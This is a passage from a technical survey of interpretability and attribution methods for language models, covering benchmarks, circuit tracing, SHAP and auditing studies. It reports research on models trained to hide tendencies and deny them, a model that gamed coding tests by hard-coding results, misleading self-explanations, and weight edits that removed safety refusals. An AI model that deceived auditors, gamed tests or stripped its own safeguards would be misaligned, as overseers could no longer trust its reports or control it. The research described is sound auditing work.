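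They present their findings as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. That seems right, since the results don't show that full training learns nothing. But anyone who claims a new design has found a model's real concepts should show that it clearly beats all three handicapped versions.

### An audit of the benchmarks

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines six measures from SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for sparse autoencoders. It checks whether each measure gives the same score when repeated, gives higher scores as an autoencoder trains, and agrees with the truth on artificial data with known directions.

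Two measures failed badly. Spurious correlation removal starts with a deliberately biased probe, for example one trained on data where all doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears after deleting the latents tied to gender. Targeted probe perturbation deletes the latents tied to one profession and checks that only the probe for that profession loses accuracy. When Chanin deleted 500 latents, both scores fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better. On the artificial data, at their standard settings, the first measure ranked a perfect autoencoder below 11 of 35 trained ones, and the second had almost no correlation with the truth.

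Sparse probing did much better, with a rank correlation with the truth of 0.48 to 0.87 for concepts the autoencoder had room to represent. The most reliable measure was a version built on the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues, where repeating the test changed the score by about 0.2 percent. Chanin could not check interpretability or causal editing against the truth, because both need real text or a real model.

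The audit also helps interpret the random-autoencoder results. For a similar autoencoder at the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, Chanin calculated that scores from two single runs of the original one-latent probing test must differ by at least 0.035 to be reliably different. The gap between 0.72 and 0.69 is smaller than that, so it is not reliable. The threshold for interpretability is 0.016, so the gap between 0.90 and 0.87 probably reflects a small but real advantage for full training.

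Small differences between designs are even harder to detect. Chanin trained four variants of one design, with three seeds each, and applied 34 measures. The variants differed by more than random variation on only seven measures, four of which measured reconstruction. Many published improvements to sparse autoencoders are based on differences of this size. Kantamneni and colleagues had earlier compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant.

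### Finding what nobody thought to look for

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) defends sparse autoencoders by distinguishing known concepts from unknown ones. The negative results come from tasks in which the researcher names a concept and a latent is used to detect it or make the model express it. Besides the probing study, the paper cites an evaluation of 500 concepts in which prompting and fine-tuning both steered a model better than latents did. Such results led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to deprioritize sparse autoencoders. But an autoencoder, unlike a probe, can list concepts that nobody has labelled.

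Their main example is a study in which Movva's team looked for what makes people click on news headlines. The team trained an autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the latents that best predicted clicks, and turned the latents' labels into hypotheses. More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than those from topic models or from asking a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful. The second example is a study of how a language model writes rhymes, in which a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the line that ended with that word.

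Sparse autoencoders can still be useful for finding hypotheses when their latents are unreliable, because researchers can test a hypothesis without the latent that led to it. They can label headlines for the concept directly and check whether the concept predicts clicks. If the latent's label was misleading, the researchers lose time but do not reach a false conclusion.

Kantamneni and colleagues partly test the defence, because their latents also revealed unexpected flaws in two datasets. In a dataset of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, one latent often disagreed with the labels and was usually right. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25 percent of the labels. In a dataset of human and AI writing, the best latents responded to punctuation, which revealed that the AI texts ended with a full stop more often than the human ones.

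Ordinary logistic regression also exposed both flaws. That weakens the claim that discovery requires latents, but the researchers tried the simpler method only after they had learned from the latents what to look for. A single probe also gives only one direction per task, while latents can separate several influences. The evidence so far favours latents for generating ideas, but Movva's comparison is one of few against strong alternatives.

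Checking the concepts an autoencoder finds does not reveal the ones it misses. In the artificial data, most autoencoders recovered only the most common directions. Absorption also hides concepts in particular cases, and training with a different seed produces a different list. An autoencoder is most likely to miss rare concepts, which are the kind an auditor would most like to discover.

Suppose an auditor runs a sparse autoencoder on a language model that reads loan files, and a latent labelled "postcodes" is active just before many refusals. She can edit the postcode in those files and run the model again. If refusals turn into approvals, she has shown that the postcode mattered, whatever the latent represents. If no such latent appears, the model may still use postcodes, so she should run the same test anyway.

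## Tracing a decision through the model's internal representations

An auditor who edits the postcode in a loan file learns whether it changes the decision, but not how. To find out how, researchers combine attribution with reading the model's internal representations. They score internal units, such as latents, by their effect on the output, then score the input features by their effect on those units.

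### Activation patching

Activation patching runs the model on one input x, replaces a unit's activation h with the value h′ it has on a second input, and computes the remaining layers as usual. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, define the unit's effect as

effect = m(x with h set to h′) − m(x)

where m is a number computed from the output. If x is "The teacher" and the second input is "The teachers", m could be log P("are") − log P("is"). A unit with a large effect then helps the model choose the verb.

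The small loan network computes its refusal score as u₁ − u₂ + 0 × u₃, where u₁ = ReLU(a + b), u₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1) and u₃ = c. We can patch in activations from an accepted applicant with a = b = c = 0:

| Unit | Refused applicant | Accepted applicant | Refusal score after patching | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 2 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| u₂ | 1 | 0 | 2 | +1 |
| u₃ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Patching u₃ changes nothing, even though it holds the postcode.

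Clearing the missed payment lowers u₁ from 2 to 1 and u₂ from 1 to 0. The two changes cancel, so the score stays at 1. Occlusion also gives the missed payment an attribution of zero, but it doesn't show that the payment changes two units that have opposite effects on the score.

Patching shares some weaknesses with removing inputs. No real applicant has u₁ = 0 and u₂ = 1, so the network never normally produces the score of −1 in the first row. In a large model, later layers may react unpredictably to such combinations. Patching one unit at a time can also miss a unit that another unit duplicates. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka Attribution* that a complete account would require testing every combination of n units, which takes 2ⁿ runs.

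### The gradient approximation

Even patching units singly takes one run per unit, and a model can have millions of latents. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from two forward passes and one backward pass:

effect ≈ (h′ − h) · ∂m/∂h

The gradient, computed at the original input, is 1, −1 and 0 for u₁, u₂ and u₃, so the estimates are −2, +1 and 0. They are exact because the score is a weighted sum of the units.

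The estimate fails one step earlier, at the sum a + b, which feeds into both u₁ and u₂ and equals 2 for the refused applicant. The score has saturated there and the gradient is zero, so the estimated effect of setting the sum to 0 is zero, while the true effect is −1. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over values between 2 and 0, which gives 1/2 and the correct estimate of 1/2 × (−2) = −1.

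Marks and colleagues found the same pattern in Pythia-70M. The simple estimate was accurate for most latents but too low in the earliest layers, where much nonlinear computation still follows. Averaging over ten points made it much more accurate there. This takes more computation, because the analyst cannot process two units in parallel if one feeds into the other.

*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) notes that such approximations can require the measure m to have a nonzero gradient. A bare yes/no decision has a zero gradient almost everywhere, so an analyst should use the score that determines it as m.

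### Sparse feature circuits

A circuit is a part of a network that produces a particular behaviour. Marks and colleagues built circuits out of latents. They trained sparse autoencoders throughout Pythia-70M and wrote each set of activations as

h = Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ + constant + error

where zᵢ is the value of latent i, dᵢ is its direction, and the error is whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild. The sum is exact, so rewriting the activations this way doesn't change the model's output. Marks and colleagues estimated the effect of every latent and error term, kept those above a threshold, and did the same for the connections between them.

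They tested the method on verb agreement, in sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete" and not "managers". To measure how much a circuit explains, they set everything outside it to its average value and computed

[m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)] / [m(full model) − m(empty circuit)]

Fewer than 100 latents and error terms explained most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons explained only half. The comparison isn't quite fair, because one error term can contain everything an autoencoder missed at that point in the model. Removing the error terms from the residual stream, which connects the layers, severely disrupted the model.

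The circuit that Marks and colleagues interpreted in detail is also less complete than the headline result suggests. Its 86 nodes explain 21 percent of performance. Some of its latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the clause after the subject and carry the subject's number to the end of that clause, and a third group promotes the matching verb form.

The best evidence that such circuits are useful is that Marks and colleagues used one to repair a biased classifier. They trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. They found 67 latents behind its decisions, judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession, and set those to zero. Accuracy on a balanced set of biographies rose from 62 to 88.5 percent. Retraining the edited classifier on the same biased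 data raised it to 93 percent, matching a classifier trained on balanced data. The latents' labels may have been imprecise, but they were accurate enough for the researchers to remove the gender shortcut without any examples that separated gender from profession.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trace the route for a single prompt. Besides attention, each layer of a transformer has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, replaced the MLPs with a transcoder. A transcoder is like a sparse autoencoder, except that it predicts an MLP's output from its input. Its units are latents too. In their version, a latent reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones:

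predicted MLP output at layer ℓ = Σ (decoder from layer k to ℓ) × (latents at layer k), for all k ≤ ℓ

The result is a replacement model. For a language model with 18 layers, the largest one predicted the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. (The test left out prompts that the original got wrong or found easy.) That is too inaccurate for explaining particular decisions, so Ameisen and colleagues make two corrections for each prompt:

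- They add an error term at every layer and token, equal to the MLP's real output minus the transcoder's prediction.
- They fix the attention weights and the rescaling factors at their values in the original model.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original, but only on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

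With so much held fixed, the remaining connections are simple. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error terms and the likely output tokens. The connection from node s to node t is

A(s → t) = (value of s) × (weight from s to t)

and the connections into a latent add up to its value before its threshold applies.

If we treat the loan network's units as latents, the missed payment contributes +1 to the refusal score through u₁ and −1 through u₂. Adding the paths gives zero, just as gradient × input does. Ameisen and colleagues avoid such cancellation by taking absolute values and rescaling the connections into each node to sum to 1. They then add up all paths of every length:

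influence = A + A² + A³ + …

u₁ now accounts for 2/3 of the influence on the score, and u₂ for 1/3. The missed payment supplies half of u₁ and a third of u₂, so its influence is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 4/9. Low income also gets 4/9, the constant inside u₂ gets 1/9, and the postcode gets nothing. However, these scores no longer show whether a field raised or lowered the output.

Real graphs can have millions of connections. Removing the least influential nodes typically shrinks a graph by a factor of ten, and the graph then explains about 20 percent less of the behaviour.

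### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million latents. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". After the researchers had grouped related latents by hand, the graph showed this route:

1. Latents for "Dallas" activate latents for Texas.
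2. Latents for "capital" activate latents that promote naming a capital.
3. The Texas latents and the capital-naming latents together activate latents that promote "Austin".

A shortcut that skips the intermediate step operates alongside this route.

Lindsey and colleagues then tested the route in the original model. Pushing the Dallas latents below zero weakened the Texas latents but barely affected the capital-naming ones, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the capital-naming latents made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

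In the most convincing test, the researchers found the latents for California with a prompt about Oakland, then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas latents and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". Because the prompt still said "Dallas", this shows that the model's answer depends on an internal representation of the state. Changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" in the prompt would have shown only that the city matters.

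Barez and colleagues recommend four tests for such a claim. Removing the units should disrupt the behaviour, the units alone should be enough to produce it, swapping them should change the output accordingly, and other behaviours should stay the same. The Dallas experiments cover removal and swapping well. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to test whether their simplified diagrams are sufficient, because the diagrams omit necessary but uninteresting parts.

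### When a graph misses the cause

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including the Dallas example. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

A graph can also mispredict the original model. Ameisen and colleagues compared one latent's influence on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first latent from the original model. They found a rank correlation of 0.72, which is good enough for choosing experiments. But when they disturbed the original model and the replacement model behind the graph in the same way, the effects were similar one layer later and diverged more in later layers. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, also checks its graphs by removing latents from the original model.

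A graph treats the attention weights as fixed, so it cannot explain why a token received attention. Asked when the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose "(B) 1945" from a list. The graph traced the answer to a latent for tokens that follow "(b)", but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found latents that seem to mark correct answers only after further investigation. A graph for a loan refusal could similarly lead back to the sentence about the missed payment without showing why the model attended to it.

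Error terms can completely hide the cause of a decision. When someone used scrambled spelling to ask for malware, the model refused, but Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the refusal to its source because nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms. This is a serious limitation for incident investigators because attackers often disguise their text.

Attribution graphs also omit inactive latents by default. Lindsey and colleagues found that latents for familiar names suppress others that would make the model decline to answer. To explain an invented answer, an analyst therefore needs to know why the latents for declining stayed inactive, which usually means comparing the prompt with a similar one that activates them.

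Other researchers can now check such claims. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for tracing circuits in models with public weights. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe how researchers from five organisations replicated and extended the work. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a model that processes images as well as text.

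### SHAP scores for latents

An approach that takes less compute is to train a probe on the latents and use SHAP to find which latents the probe relies on. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether those latents also affect the model's output. They trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using GPT-2's latents at the last token. They then took 116 latents that were active often enough and had a nonzero weight in the linear probe, increased each one in GPT-2, and measured how much the score of "wonderful" rose relative to "awful".

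The table gives the rank correlations between the attributions and these measured effects. "Size" ignores the sign of both.

| Attribution | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.256 | −0.054 (not significant) |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.096 (not significant) | 0.410 |
| SHAP, small neural network as probe | 0.279 | −0.157 (not significant) |

SHAP partly identified which latents had large effects, but it didn't reliably indicate the direction of those effects. The linear probe's weights, which require no extra computation, indicated direction much more reliably.

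Part of this failure comes from averaging. For a linear probe, the SHAP value of latent j in one sentence is wⱼ(zⱼ − μⱼ), where wⱼ is its weight and μⱼ is its average over 100 reference sentences. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged these values over 2,000 other sentences, which gives

wⱼ × (average of zⱼ over the 2,000 sentences − average over the 100)

Both sets are random samples from the same collection, so the size and sign of the difference in brackets are mostly due to chance. The weight wⱼ keeps its sign. It also estimates what happens when the latent increases, which is closer to what the experiment tested. SHAP values for individual sentences predicted direction somewhat better, with an average correlation of 0.144 among active latents when the researchers removed latents instead of increasing them.

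A deeper problem is that SHAP explains the probe, which GPT-2 doesn't use. Suppose the postcode always matches the missed payment, and an analyst trains a probe on the loan network's units to detect missed payments. The probe can rely entirely on u₃. SHAP would correctly report this, but increasing u₃ would not change any refusal. The weights in the GPT-2 experiment also describe the probe. They predicted direction fairly well, presumably because some latents that accompany positive reviews also make GPT-2 favour positive words, but only the intervention could establish that the latents have this effect.

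The evidence is limited to one layer of one small model. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the test on ten random sets of 20 latents, no correlation remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

They also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed the sentiment. SHAP identified the latents that changed when they added a clause such as "it was wonderful" (AUROC 0.792), but did barely better than chance when they deleted a sentiment word (0.520). They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many latents. The position of the edit may also matter, since the added text was always near the last token, where they read the latents, while a deleted word could be anywhere in the sentence.

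### Learning the scores from interventions

Matryoshka attribution, the method of Arora and colleagues, learns its scores from interventions on the model. Each component, such as an attention head or a latent, has a score S. At every training step, the method draws a random number k and gives each component a value α between 0 and 1:

α = sigmoid(S + c), with c chosen so that the α values sum to k

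It then sets each component to α × (its normal value) + (1 − α) × (its value on a second input) and adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. Because k varies, the scores give one ranking that works for circuits of every size. One plain training step from equal scores gives, on average, a form of Integrated Gradients, and further training improves on it.

On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, the method scored 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. But a circuit that reproduced the model exactly at every size would score about 1, so a score of 5.6 means that the circuits favor the right answer much more strongly than the model does. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has no upper limit. They therefore also tested how small a circuit could be and still favor the right answer. On that test, their method was either ahead of Integrated Gradients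 or close behind.

They got a more direct result by using the same idea to identify 1 percent of the weights in a Llama model. Returning those weights to their values before safety training removed most refusals of harmful requests and hardly changed the model's scores on general knowledge and mathematics.

Arora and colleagues argue that the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply to their own method, because it optimises directly for the user's question. However, the method learns one set of scores for a whole dataset, so it could show which components usually matter for loan refusals, but not which ones mattered for a particular applicant.

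### Latents behind tool calls

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) used latents to study when AI agents need a tool, such as a search for market data. Just before each step, a probe on the latents predicted whether the task required a tool. It was right 75.3 percent of the time for GPT-OSS 20B and 71.4 percent for Gemma 3 27B. Probes on the raw activations did better, but Tatsat and Shater prefer latents because an auditor can inspect them.

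To see which latents mattered, the researchers set the top ten for GPT-OSS to zero, which reversed the probe's prediction in 4 of 10 cases. This shows what the probe relied on but, as they acknowledge, not what drove the agent's own decision, because they changed only the probe's input.

Their other results suggest that the probe tracks what the task requires rather than what the agent is about to do. In a replay of recorded tasks, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool in 34 percent of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged about 75 percent of those failures. In the main test, the probe detected 74 percent of all steps that needed a tool. So it seems about equally likely to signal a need whether or not the agent acts on it, which makes it useful for catching missed calls but not for explaining them. The labels of its top latents, such as "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal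 language", also suggest that it responds partly to the topic of the conversation. Testing whether these latents drive tool calls would require changing them while the agent is choosing its next step and checking whether its choice changes.

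## Comparing the methods on models with known decision rules

When two methods give different reasons for the same decision, nobody can tell which is right without knowing how the model decides. Researchers can get around this by planting a rule, which means training a model until it reliably follows a rule they chose. They can then apply each method to that model and check its answers against the rule.

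A fair comparison also has to include simply questioning the model. If a language model truthfully tells an auditor that it refuses anyone who has missed a payment, a tool that finds the same rule in its activations adds nothing. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this problem the elicitation confounder and prove a limit on what a tool can add. Suppose an auditor has seen some of a model's decisions and its explanation, and now has to predict its decision on a new input. Then

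gain in best possible accuracy from the tool ≤ √(I/2)

where I is the information, in nats (about 1.44 bits each), that the tool's output gives about the new decision beyond what the auditor already knows.

Suppose the postcode matched the missed payment in every loan decision the auditor has seen. She then cannot tell whether the lender uses the missed payment (a + b − ab) or the postcode (c + b − cb). If a new applicant has a missed payment and a normal income but lives outside the postcode, the lender would refuse him under the first formula and accept him under the second, so she can only guess. She could find out which field the lender uses from the gradient for an applicant with a normal income, which is 1 for that field and 0 for the other. This would raise her accuracy on applicants like the new one from 50 to 100 percent. That gain of 0.5 is within the limit of 0.59, since I is ln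 2 = 0.69. If the model had already output a correct statement of its rule, I would be zero and the gradient could not help.

### Pando

Zhong and colleagues' benchmark, Pando, consists of 720 fine-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters. Each version makes one kind of yes/no decision: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request to an AI system violates its policy. Every case has ten named fields, five with two possible values, such as new or used, and five with numbers, such as the price.

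Each planted rule is a random decision tree of depth 1 to 4. A tree of depth 2 might check whether the car is new and then whether its price is above a threshold that differs for new and used cars. Every path through a tree of depth d checks the same d fields, and the other fields have no effect. Each model learned its rule from 100,000 examples in about 1,000 phrasings. Zhong and colleagues kept only models that made the right decision in more than 95 percent of new cases.

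They also taught a third of the models to give their true rule as the reason for each decision. They taught another third to give a false reason, taken from a different tree that shared no fields with the true one. The rest learned only to make the decisions.

The auditor in these tests is itself a language model, GPT-5.1. It sees ten random cases with the model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool on the same ten cases, and writes down the rule it infers. GPT-4.1 then applies this rule to 90 other cases, and accuracy is the share of the model's decisions that it predicts correctly. A second measure, F1, checks whether the inferred rule names the right fields:

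F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the named fields that are in the true rule and R is the share of the true rule's fields that the auditor named. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Information besides the ten examples | Accuracy, no explanations | Accuracy, faithful explanations | Accuracy, misleading explanations | F1, no explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
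| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Plain gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 |

On models that had not learned to explain themselves, the most helpful method was RelP, which passes credit backward by relevance-propagation rules. It raised accuracy by 4.7 percentage points and F1 by 16.8. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable gain in any of the three groups. Asking the model worked best when its explanations were faithful but made the auditor slightly less accurate when they were misleading. RelP did almost equally well in all three groups, so it suits an auditor who cannot tell whether a model is honest.

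The accuracy gains are smaller than the F1 gains because predicting a decision requires knowing the thresholds as well as the fields. A tree of depth 4 has 15 branching points, and an auditor can learn little about their thresholds from ten examples. At that depth, RelP reached 60.8 percent accuracy, against 57.2 percent for the examples alone. Its F1 score was 56.7, against 34.0 for the examples alone, but an auditor who named all ten fields would score 57.1.

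Part of RelP's accuracy gain may also come from compensating for GPT-5.1's weak inference from examples. Zhong and colleagues ran a simple program that samples decision trees consistent with the ten examples and takes a majority vote. Without using the model's internals, it reached 77.1 percent accuracy on models without explanations and 78.5 percent on those with misleading ones, almost the same as RelP. The program relied on the fact that the rule was a decision tree, which nobody would know about a real model. RelP's lead in naming the right fields is more convincing, because the program's F1 was only 68.0.

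With three examples instead of ten, RelP's lead in accuracy was about 10 points for models that gave no explanation or a misleading one, and the lead shrank as the number of examples grew. This limits RelP's practical value, because anyone who can compute gradients can also run the model as often as they like, editing one field at a time to see which edits change the decision. Pando rules this out by fixing the cases in advance. That restriction is more realistic for long texts, where nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible edits.

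### What the tools' scores track

To find out why some tools failed, Zhong and colleagues turned each tool's output into one score per field for the five two-valued fields of 80 car-buying models, then examined what made the scores vary. A score can vary because the tool always rates some fields higher than others, because of the field's value in a particular case, or because the field is in the planted rule. Only variation due to the planted rule helps explain a decision.

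| Tool | Variance explained by which field it is | Extra variance explained by being in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3% | 56% |
| Plain gradient | 5% | 19% |
| Logit lens | 47% | 2% |
| Latents, ranked by how distinctive they are | 33% | 0.2% |
| Latents, ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The field's value never added more than 2 percent, so the logit lens mostly showed which fields the model was reading about, regardless of the model's decision rule. In a loan model, it might give the postcode a high score for every lender, including those that ignore it.

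The analysis is somewhat unfair to these tools, since their outputs are not scores for input features. Zhong and colleagues had to convert them into such scores, for example by adding up the activations of all latents whose labels mention a field. A latent that responded to the car's brand but had a vague label would not count. The sparse autoencoders were published ones for Gemma 2, trained before anyone planted the rules, so they may have had no latent for the new behaviour. The analysis also leaves out circuit tracing, whose output was so long that the researchers had to cut it to about 200,000 tokens.

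But clumsy presentation probably isn't the whole explanation. Zhong and colleagues had an AI coding agent spend 25 hours on 78 attempts to build a better auditor. The agent tried and discarded latents, attention weights and other internal signals. Its best version combined RelP with better prompts and programs that proposed candidate rules, and was at most 2 points more accurate than RelP alone.

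Pando is a small, artificial setting, with models of 2 billion parameters, rules that are shallow trees, and inputs already divided into labelled fields. It also tests whether an auditor can recover a model's general rule, not whether she can explain one decision, so a method can do well on Pando and still give our refused applicant a useless explanation. Her gradient is zero for every field. But ten applicants would usually include some with only one ground for refusal, and their gradients would show that both the missed payment and low income matter.

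### Hidden behaviours in a larger model

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools on a larger model and less tidy behaviours. They trained each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden tendencies, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and to deny it when asked. In each run, an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned one model with the help of one tool and then made ten guesses about the model's hidden tendency. The run succeeded if any guess was right.

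| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts to write the user's side of the conversation | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings for the model's own answers | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The most successful tools all used a second model to generate many prompts, and none needed access to activations. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens again gave little benefit. Activation oracles were among the better internal tools and beat ordinary conversation on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3 to 4 points on models with stronger training against confessing.

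On both benchmarks, questioning the model is hard to beat, and sparse autoencoders and the logit lens add little. But AuditBench did not test gradient-based attribution, so its results neither support nor contradict Pando's main finding.

It also suggests a second reason why tools fail, which is that the agent may not follow up a useful clue. In a model that cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results, the sparse autoencoder surfaced latents about the input and output formats of such tasks, but the agent asked only general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. In Pando, by contrast, the latents' scores contained almost no information about the rule. Sheshadri and colleagues also found one behaviour, scepticism towards AI regulation, where latents did help. On one model, the agent's successes rose from 1 in 16 runs to 8 in 16, compared with 14 for activation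 oracles and 15 for the varied openings.

### How the training method affects the comparison

A planted rule is a good test only if the tools would work similarly on rules that a model learned through ordinary training. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found that training had damaged Pando's models. On a test of general conversation, 80 of the car-buying models scored 86 percent as high as the original Gemma, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original's. When asked to explain a decision, one of them produced nothing, because it had learned to output only "yes" or "no".

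The researchers retrained all 80 models on the same rules with a gentler method, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and reran nine tools. The logit lens improved more on models that regained more general knowledge and conversational ability. Pando may therefore understate both the logit lens and the value of asking the model, though this does not show that either would match RelP.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines whenever a conversation turns to the military. They used seven training methods, which they adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. How well activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens revealed the quirk still varied greatly with the training method, and no ordinary training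 method consistently produced the models that were easiest to interpret. Models that learned the quirk during their original training were often harder to interpret than models that learned it afterwards, and models that learned it by imitating another model were usually much harder still.

These tests are harder than Pando because the tools had to detect a quirk from text unrelated to it, whereas an investigator explaining a particular decision can apply her tools to the input that produced it. Still, results differ enough between training methods that I would not rely on a ranking of tools from a single set of models with planted behaviors.

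### Models' statements about what they relied on

Faithful explanations were the best source of information in Pando, so it would be useful to train ordinary models to give them. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) studied a simple kind of explanation. A model answers a question that comes with outside information, such as a user's suggested answer, and ends with a line that names what it relied on.

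To test whether the suggestion mattered, the researchers remove it and sample four new answers. The suggestion counts as influential if the original answer matches it and at most one of the new answers does. It counts as non-influential if the original answer doesn't match it or if at least three of the new answers match it. The researchers exclude the remaining cases, where the original answer and exactly two of the new answers match the suggestion.

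The omission rate is the share of influential suggestions that a model fails to name, and the false-attribution rate is the share of non-influential ones that it names. Balanced accuracy is 1 minus the average of the two rates, so a model that always or never names the suggestion scores 0.5.

Eleven leading models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine named at most 31 percent of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini named 71 percent of influential suggestions but also 65 percent of non-influential ones, so its statements were of very little use for telling the two apart. GPT-5.5 did best, naming 55 percent of influential suggestions and 23 percent of non-influential ones.

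Zhou and colleagues' training method, CREDIT, uses the removal test to correct the model's own responses. It keeps the reasoning and the answer and rewrites only the last line, which then names the information if removing it would have changed the answer and reads "none" otherwise. The model then trains on the corrected responses. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B with users' suggestions.

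| Version | Omission rate | False-attribution rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 100% | 1% | 0.49 |
| Told to name only what changed its answer | 96% | 3% | 0.51 |
| Trained to acknowledge influence in its reasoning | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Trained with the last lines shuffled between examples | 78% | 22% | 0.50 |
| CREDIT | 14% | 14% | 0.86 |

The third row is striking because the same model acknowledged influence fairly well in its reasoning, with a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but did not repeat the acknowledgment in the part users read.

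The score of 0.86 overstates what the model learned. Simply attributing the answer to the suggestion whenever the two agree scores between 0.76 and 0.89, depending on the model and the questions. This rule does well because models seldom give a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion influenced them. A better test uses only answers that agree with the suggestion, where the rule is no better than chance. CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's score on these answers from 0.49 to 0.77.

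CREDIT trains on users' suggestions, retrieved passages, tool results and answers from another AI, and the skill carried over only partly to other kinds of information. After training, Qwen3-8B was better at crediting labels attached to a question (0.51 to 0.75) but hardly better at crediting notes in the system prompt (0.62 to 0.63). Training on users' suggestions alone made the model worse at crediting tool results, because it learned to name either the user or nothing. An agent trained that way might fail to mention a malicious web page that determined its answer.

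The removal test shares occlusion's weakness. For our refused applicant, both the missed payment and the low income would count as non-influential, so a model would have to report that it relied on neither to score perfectly. Zhou and colleagues did not have this problem because their prompts contained either one piece of information or several that pointed to different answers.

Models are also bad at predicting how missing information would affect them. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) gave ten models either the plot summary or the poster of a film, then asked for its genres and what the model would answer if it had both. Supplying the missing input changed the answer for 70 percent of films in the median test, while the models predicted a change for only about 10 percent. The 70 percent figure is high partly because adding or dropping a single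 genre counts as a change. The prompt also told models they could repeat their answer if the missing input would add nothing. When the researchers removed that sentence for two models, the median predicted rate rose from 10 to 32 percent, which was still usually too low.

### Models built for faithful attribution

Another option is to design the model so that certain attributions have to be faithful. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define faithfulness by two conditions:

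- Agreement: the scores predict how much the output changes after an intervention, to within a stated tolerance.
- Validity: the intervention produces a state that the model encountered in training, so its reaction is not just a response to damaged input.

Most methods in common use cannot guarantee both. Probes can fail on agreement, for example, and occlusion on validity.

Steerling-8B has about 8 billion parameters and learned by restoring text in which random tokens had been replaced with a mask. Attribution can therefore use the mask as a baseline that the model was trained to treat as a missing token, unlike the zeros or blanks that analysts use with ordinary language models.

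The design also makes the model use labelled concepts. Just before the step that scores possible tokens, it rewrites its activations as a sum,

activations = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + remainder

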